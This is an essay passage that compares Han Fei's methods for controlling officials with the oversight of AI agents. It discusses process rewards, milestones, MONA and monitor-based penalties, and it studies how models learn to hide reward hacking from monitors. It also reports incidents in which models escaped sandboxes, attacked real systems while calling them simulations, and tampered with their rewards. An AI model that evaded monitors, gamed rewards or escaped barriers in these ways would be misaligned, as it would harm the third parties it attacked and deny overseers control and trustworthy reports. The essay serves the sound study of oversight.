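Uesato's reward model had learned to recognize sound steps even though its labels covered only final answers. Fan and colleagues turned this side effect into a training method. Their judge reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. Training rewards the judge when its verdict is right and does not check its marks for the steps.

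One small model's score on a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. Writing out the reasoning seems to matter a great deal. In a shorter comparison, another version of the model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.7 when it gave only labels.

The researchers also derived a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must contain about which steps are right. In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, the limit is

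*U* − *E* − *V*.

Here *U* is the uncertainty about the result before the judge starts reasoning, *E* depends on how often the verdict is wrong, and *V* is the uncertainty about the result that would remain after learning which steps were right. If the result is initially as uncertain as a coin toss and the judge errs 10% of the time, *U* is 1 bit and *E* is about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right nearly settles the result, so *V* might be 0.1 bits, and the judge's reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If *V* is 0.5 bits, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

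Agents' work is often closer to the second case. If an agent answers a customer without looking up the refund policy, the error is the step it left out, and every step it took may be fine in itself. On a benchmark of agent tasks, training raised the share of cases in which the judge found the first error by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The best of the three trained models still found it only 49.1% of the time.

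An overseer can't assume that a judge with accurate verdicts also understands the steps. In a further experiment on mathematics, one model's verdicts quickly became more accurate, but its ability to find the wrong step improved at first and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong.

### Rewarding milestones

A milestone is a checkable result partway through a job. A superior who inspects a canal at every mile learns of trouble earlier than one who waits to see whether the finished canal carries water, and he doesn't have to tell anyone how to dig. Milestones also partly address the complaint in the *Book of Lord Shang* that a ruler hears the accounts only once a year.

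*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reward agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Whenever an agent completes a task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and picks out milestones, such as pressing the search button. Later attempts earn rewards for reaching these milestones in order. A failed attempt that reached three of four milestones therefore earns more than one that reached none, while a successful attempt earns nothing extra for detours. If an agent finds a better route, the language model updates the milestones.

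The researchers compared this with two other rewards on a benchmark of Android tasks, using a model with seven billion parameters.

| Training reward | All tasks completed | Hard tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.8% | 14.3% |
| Final result only | 39.7% | 9.5% |
| AI judge scores each step | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Milestones and final result | 44.0% | 19.0% |

The differences on hard tasks look large, but the figures correspond to three, two, three and four successes out of 21, so one task more or less could change the conclusion. The advantage of milestones across all tasks is better evidence. Milestones also ranked first for a smaller model and in most of the comparisons on web shopping and simulated household tasks.

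The method still depends on an automatic check of the final result to identify successful attempts for the language model. The program also decides whether a step reaches a milestone by comparing two short written descriptions, so an agent could get credit for pressing the search button even if the search failed. For a high-stakes job, it would be safer to check the screen or the database.

### Approving actions by foresight

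An overseer who uses milestones or final checks judges what has already happened. She can instead approve or reject each proposed action based on its expected effects, and train the agent only on those judgments. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) call this MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to seek approval only for its next step, while the overseer considers the long-term effects.

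The shop's agent might first write tests for the postage code and then repair it. Suppose the repair would pass 60% of the time with strict tests and 95% with weak ones. If the agent is rewarded whenever the repair passes, training will push it to write weak tests. Under MONA, the overseer reads the tests before the agent starts the repair and gives strict tests a higher score. The reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether the repair later passes, so the agent gains nothing by making the repair easier.

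*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* discusses a version of this idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky. In that version, the agent may think for five hours out of sight before proposing an email, as long as it can't affect the outside world during that time. The overseer judges only the email. The essential rule is that no training reward passes back through a real action and its consequences. If an action gains the agent money or influence that helps it do better later, the agent earns no extra reward for that action.

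The essay accepts that MONA would stop training from reinforcing such behaviour, but not that this makes a capable agent safe, because the agent may still develop its own aims about the future while learning to predict what the overseer will approve. The agent also has a reason to write persuasive explanations, which may become misinformation where the overseer can't check them.

MONA can reduce performance because the overseer's understanding is limited. Suppose an odd-looking set of tests would catch a fifth more faults than the usual ones, but the overseer can't see why and scores it low. With ordinary training on real results, the agent could learn that these tests work better. Under MONA, the agent will drop them unless the overseer studies the results herself and changes her mind. That is slower, and it brings back some of the pressure to produce good-looking results, because her scores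 then depend partly on those results.

Han Fei's ruler also considers a proposal before the work starts, but he then rewards or punishes the minister by the result. Under MONA, the overseer considers the proposal in advance, and the result does not change the agent's reward. This protects the agent from blame for bad luck, as when a well-planned canal runs dry in a drought, but it also lets the agent keep its reward for a plan that impressed the overseer and then failed.

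### Watching the reasoning without rewarding it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer who reads it may find an open statement that the agent is about to cheat. Penalizing such statements in training can teach the agent to leave them out.

Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 jobs and its reasoning reveals the cheating in 60 of them. After the agent is trained with a penalty, the monitor raises no alarms. The agent may have stopped cheating, or it may cheat as often as before without writing about it. The overseer can no longer tell which from the monitor alone, so she would need separate evidence, such as the shop's hidden orders.

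Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models did learn to hide their reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, summarize the earlier work as showing that penalizing reward hacking found by a monitor in a model's reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and make the reasoning misleading. They add that later research found a similar risk when the monitor reads only the model's output. So keeping the reasoning out of the reward is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Uesato and colleagues caution that even without such pressure, the written steps may not match what happens inside the model.

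Wong and colleagues directly studied penalties on outputs. They trained a small model that did not write out its reasoning on three tasks with loopholes: writing code, answering medical questions and writing short biographies. They used two kinds of monitor, an AI judge that read the answers and a probe that checked the model's internal activity for signs of cheating. On the coding task, most training runs ended in reward hacking even though the researchers penalized answers the monitor flagged.

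A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. The researchers built artificial monitors that made mistakes at random, and those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or greater accuracy. This is because a model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's mistakes during training, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When the model learned to evade one AI judge, that judge became 43% less accurate, and three other judges not used in its training became 30% to 34% less accurate. An overseer therefore can't rely on a second AI judge to catch whatever the first has started to miss.

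Penalties had to be strong to have an effect, but strong penalties also increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid the probe. However, the model still cheated in some runs, in ways the probe had missed from the start.

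Making the problems easier reduced the share of unmonitored coding runs that ended in reward hacking from 100% to 60%, probably because the model could get more reward from honest work. On the medical questions, combining easier problems with a more sensitive and more capable judge reduced excessive agreement with patients to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. Even so, the researchers conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. They tested only one model, with four billion parameters.

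The shop's owner can still learn a lot from the agent's reasoning if she uses it to improve the job. When an alarm leads her to a test that the agent can cheat, she can fix the test. Cheating then no longer earns a reward, and nothing in the agent's training rewards it for writing less openly about what it is doing.

### Choosing for a particular job

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest rewarding results when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and judging steps otherwise. For example, people can train a program to arrange the parts of a computer chip by measuring the chip's area and power use, while judging each placement would take an expert. The rule doesn't account for the harm an agent can do before anyone measures the result, or for the effort of checking.

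| Question | Rely mainly on the result if | Judge the steps as well if |
|---|---|---|
| Could a step do irreversible harm? | Someone can undo any mistake | Someone could not undo it, so approval must come first |
| When will the result show? | Within hours or days | After months, or never |
| How good is the final check? | It covers nearly everything that matters | It would miss serious faults |
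| Does the overseer understand the steps? | No, even after an explanation | Yes, or she could with a little help |
| What does reading the steps cost? | More than the loss it would prevent | Less than the loss it would prevent |

The last row needs a rough calculation. Let *q* be the chance that a serious fault gets past the final check, *d* the chance that reading the steps would catch it, and *L* the loss it would cause. Reading the steps is worth its cost, *C*, when

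*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

For the postage repair, the owner can test the new code on hidden orders, restore the old code in minutes and refund customers. Suppose 2% of repairs contain a serious fault that the tests miss, each fault costs $500, and reading the log would catch half of them. Reading the log then saves $5 per repair on average. If it takes an hour and costs $40, she should rely on the result and read only an occasional log to see what her tests are missing. If the code also handles customers' card details, a fault might cost $50,000, and reading the log would save $500 on average.

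A literature review, by contrast, is a case for judging the steps as well. Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether iron supplements would help a certain group of patients. No final check exists, and the doctor could learn very little from one patient's recovery, but the doctor can understand the steps. Ought suggests clarifying the question, searching for studies, and checking whether each study's participants resemble these patients, whether it was a randomized trial, and whether it has serious flaws. The agent then summarizes the studies that remain.

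The doctor should approve the question and the rules for excluding studies before the search begins. A program can confirm that the papers exist. Rereading every excluded paper would take too long, but the doctor can reread a random sample of thirty. If one in ten exclusions were wrong, the sample would include at least one mistake 96% of the time. The doctor should also run a few searches of their own, because a study the agent never found won't be on the list of exclusions.

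For a change to a live system, the first row of the table matters most. Suppose the shop's agent has to merge duplicate customer accounts and delete the spares. Comparing the database before and after would reveal a wrong merge, but perhaps only after the customer's order history has been lost. The owner should approve the matching rule and the deletion command in advance, test them on a copy of the database, and then have the agent merge twenty accounts and inspect those before allowing the rest. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would lose $50,000, a review that catches 80% of such faults saves $400 on average, which is worth an hour of her time.

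She can also make the job safer by having the agent hide the spare accounts for a month instead of deleting them. Complaints then have time to arrive, and she can undo a mistake. This matters most when she doesn't understand the command the agent wants to run. Her approval would then give little protection, and a final check would come too late, so she should not allow the deletion until someone who understands the command has read it.

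## Testing whether lessons about officials hold for AI agents

A lesson about controlling officials can fail for AI agents if it depends on something that officials have and agents lack. To test a lesson, an overseer can identify the mechanism that made it true of officials, then check whether AI agents have that mechanism.

Officials had to state what they would achieve before starting work, because anyone who sets a goal afterwards can choose one he has already met. That reason doesn't depend on ambition or fear, so it applies equally to a program. Severe punishment, however, deters an official only if he expects it and wants to avoid it, and an AI agent may not do either.

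| Lesson | Why it worked on officials | Do AI agents have the same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim before the work | Anyone can choose a target to suit a finished result | Yes |
| Keep the choice of inspection secret | Officials neglect whatever they know nobody will inspect | Yes, if the agent can learn or guess what its overseer checks |
| Punish severely | Officials foresee the punishment and want to avoid it | Only partly, since training can change an agent that foresees nothing |
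| Set officials to watch one another | Each gains by exposing another | Only if developers reward exposure, and copies may all miss the same fault |
| Promote people who did well in junior posts | A man's habits stay much the same | Yes for the same version on similar work, but not for its successor |

The answers in the last column are inferences from how developers build and run agents, and experiments could overturn them.

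### Fear of punishment and training

A magistrate who hears that the king has executed a colleague for losing grain may guard his own store more carefully. His goals are the same, but he now expects to be punished if he loses grain. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent directly, so the agent need not know about the score, fear it or remember it. While an official understates what he can achieve because he is afraid of missing his promise, a model may do so simply because training has rewarded safe answers.

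Accidental rewards can therefore teach lasting habits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It also exploited a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. A king could dismiss a magistrate who had learned to flatter inspectors, but he couldn't undo what the magistrate had learned.

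Better inspection also affects AI agents differently from officials. A better inspector makes an official more careful or more cunning. Wang and colleagues point out that when developers improve an evaluator and retrain a model against it, they change what the model learns. The model may improve on the qualities the evaluator can judge and get worse on the others.

Some agents act on what they think will earn a reward, as OpenAI's agents did when they searched for the scorer in July 2026. OpenAI can measure this tendency by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader prefers one way of writing a loop and European law requires another. In the second copy's documents, the grader prefers the second way and the law requires the first. If the first copy writes loops the first way 70% of the time and the second copy does so 40% of the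 time, the gap of 30 percentage points shows that the grader's preference influences the model more than the law does. An agent with a large gap resembles Han Fei's minister, who studies what the ruler rewards, so lessons that depend on that habit should apply better to it.

### Copying, rerunning and inspecting an agent

Developers can more or less return an AI agent to an earlier situation and change one fact. A ruler who suspected a magistrate of theft could question him, but had no way to run such a test.

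In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave it to them. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation.

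The researchers restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. Anthropic had at first accepted the model's stated belief, but now concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing.

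Reruns can also show that good behaviour was luck. A second model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it went on attacking in most of the reruns. The one good run was therefore weak evidence that the model would avoid harming real targets.

Examining the internal workings of Mythos 5 added only weak evidence about what it had believed, but such methods have sometimes revealed more. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested. This raised misbehaviour by up to 20 percentage points, whereas telling the model that the scenario had no real consequences had made no difference. Han Fei's ruler had no comparable way to make a man in the great hall behave as if he were alone.

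A drawback of copying is that copies share faults. In another of the four incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. It had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and the model treated the shared name as permission. Officials have to recognize a common interest before they cover for one another, but copies can make the same mistake without any contact. So although a hundred runs of one model are a good way to measure how often it fails, they don't provide a hundred independent opinions.

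### When learning to cheat spreads to other conduct

The most important difference is that rewarding one kind of cheating can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers had already found that training a model to write insecure code could make it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a similar effect from reward hacking.

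Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The researchers told a model already trained on large amounts of text how to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training text. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, taken from Anthropic's own training. Finally, they gave it six tests for other kinds of misconduct.

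The model had learned to cheat, as expected. According to CyberScoop, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and pretended to share its trainers' aims. The Decoder reports that nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive.

The effect depended on how the instructions described cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives five such wordings. They range from a request to cheat at every opportunity, because this helps developers test their tasks, to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so badly. In Anthropic's study, strict prohibitions made sabotage and lying more likely, while models permitted to cheat still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call giving such permission during training "inoculation prompting".

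*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests that models learn to associate cheating with general misalignment from their pretraining text. If so, training a model to cheat against instructions also trains it to act like a character who would do that, while a model with permission to cheat is only following instructions.

### How well the finding has held up

Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread of misconduct and its prevention in a 70-billion-parameter model, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. On their misalignment scale, where higher is worse, models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

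Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute got less consistent results from four other models. One model's misalignment rate averaged 12.8% across the six tests, but nearly 11 points of that came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In one setup, the largest model became less misaligned. Jose and Stastny note that the team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Cheating evidently leads to misalignment in some models, but not always.

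Anthropic has since trained a much more capable model on 80 of its real training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models went as far. The behaviour looks more like an extreme drive to score well than general malice. Flawed environments are common enough to matter. In a spring 2026 review, the company flagged problems, including reward hacking and broken tasks, in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

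Inoculation prompting may hide some of the problem. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained with instructions that described a loophole cheated almost every time, but almost never once the researchers removed the description. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test without reminders of the training can miss what a model has learned.

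GPT-4o, trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was asked to answer in the form of computer code, even though only a fifth of its training examples were insecure code. In models trained with inoculation prompting, the misconduct could return when an instruction resembled the one used in training, even if it meant the opposite. Most of these models learned by imitating examples they had not written. The problem was smaller, but still present, when a model learned from its own outputs.

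### Why Han Fei has no such minister

Han Fei doesn't describe ministers who change in this way, because he assumes that they were already selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinkers in his tradition believed that both commoners and elites would always covet riches and fame. If a ruler rewards a magistrate for a false harvest report, the magistrate and his neighbours learn that false reports are rewarded. Han Fei would not expect the magistrate to start framing his colleagues too unless he could gain by it, but in Anthropic's study the misconduct spread to acts that nobody had rewarded.

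Permission also affects ministers and models differently. It matters to a minister because it removes the risk of punishment, but permission to cheat changed the model's later behaviour even though cheating earned a reward either way.

Han Fei's opponents offer a closer parallel. Confucius says in the *Analects* that people governed by regulations and punishments will stay out of trouble but have no sense of shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will feel shame and correct themselves. On this view, how a ruler controls people affects what sort of people they become. The parallel is loose, since Confucius was not describing how rewarding one fault leads to other faults.

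### Whether to rely on character

Han Fei argues against relying on character with a story in chapter 33. While Duke Wen of Jin was in exile, a follower called Ji Zheng got lost carrying the duke's food and went hungry rather than eat it. After the duke returned to power and captured the town of Yuan, he put Ji Zheng in charge of it, reasoning that such a man would not use the town to rebel. An official objected that a wise ruler relies on being impossible to deceive rather than on other people's honesty.

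The objection is strong. A meal is a small temptation compared with a town and its soldiers, so the duke had evidence about the wrong situation. Even if he was right about Ji Zheng, he would have to judge the next hundred appointments equally well. A system of checks that works on selfish men can still work when the duke misjudges one of them.

Confucians reply that checks need honest people to run them. Xunzi, a Confucian who was supposedly Han Fei's teacher, says that tallies exist to create trust, but if a ruler is fond of scheming, dishonest officials will use them to cheat. Rules also don't cover every case, as the magistrate with a full granary and a starving county found, and then the ruler has to depend on the official's judgment. Smith (2024), in *Legalism Reconsidered*, argues that Han Fei's system needs such a large bureaucracy that it can't adapt quickly in a crisis. Smith would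 keep its laws but also educate people to care about the state's long-term interests.

Han Fei could still ask how a ruler is to distinguish a virtuous man from one who talks like one.

### Training values and building barriers

Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws. They were trying to give the model a useful belief before it learned to cheat. Its answers then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than every model that had cheated without training on the documents. An examiner who only asked about its beliefs would have thought the training had worked.

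The method worked when the researchers taught the model a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, but failed when they tried to override an old one. They tested only one model, and companies that train values into their models may use far more material than the researchers did.

Other evidence is more favourable to training values. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which few overseers would accept. The newer models took that action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so their rate on real systems could be quite different.

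Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The headline implies that misconduct in small matters predicts misconduct in large ones, and the November 2025 study gives some support for this in AI models. Duke Wen instead inferred good conduct in large matters from good conduct in small ones. That inference remains weak for AI models, because a model can behave well until it encounters something that resembles its training.

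Barriers can restrain an agent without anyone having to judge its character. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. But barriers can fail, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown weakness. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

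An agent's values also affect how well a barrier holds. If each escape attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting out, while one that stops at the barrier stays in. So overseers have good reason to train values as well as build barriers. But they should still decide how much access to give an agent mainly by what the barriers can withstand, because it is easier to test a barrier by attacking it than to establish what an agent values.

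### Objections to the historical comparison

The Chinese sources are partisan, and much is missing. Han librarians listed ten books under the tradition, but six disappeared and only two survived fairly complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The surviving books can also be inconsistent. Pines notes in *Submerged by Absolute Power* (2013) that Han Fei ridicules winning the people's hearts in one chapter and calls it essential in another.

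This would defeat a claim that Han Fei's methods usually worked. It matters less for a proposed mechanism, because researchers can test that directly on AI agents. Evidence is less reliable when a suspect can alter it, whether or not Tian Ying's clerks ever scraped their tallies. A reader could also find a story in a book of fifty-five chapters to match almost any result about AI. The transfer test guards against this only if it sometimes rejects a parallel, as it does with the one about misconduct spreading from a single rewarded fault.

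A second objection is that Han Fei served the ruler, whose interest was not the public's. Goldin reads him that way, but Wang and Chang, whom Pines cites, think he ultimately wanted to benefit the people. Pines argues that Han Fei saw monarchy as the only way to hold society together but knew that rulers were often inadequate. He therefore wanted the ruler to interfere as little as possible, which risked giving real power to the ministers Han Fei distrusted.

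A partial reply is that an accurate count of grain is useful whatever the ruler wants to do with it. But the procedure does not make a ruler's aims good, and better control over officials or AI agents can help a bad overseer do more harm.

The third objection is that Qin's empire collapsed after about fifteen years. Some blame harsh Legalist punishments for provoking revolt, though Smith notes that this explanation is disputed. The Han historian Sima Tan thought the tradition's approach could work once but not constantly. Yet the Han dynasty kept many Qin institutions, including annual accounts, and lasted about four centuries, so checking officials' results did not by itself doom a state. Harsh punishment may have doomed Qin, but there is no way to test that.
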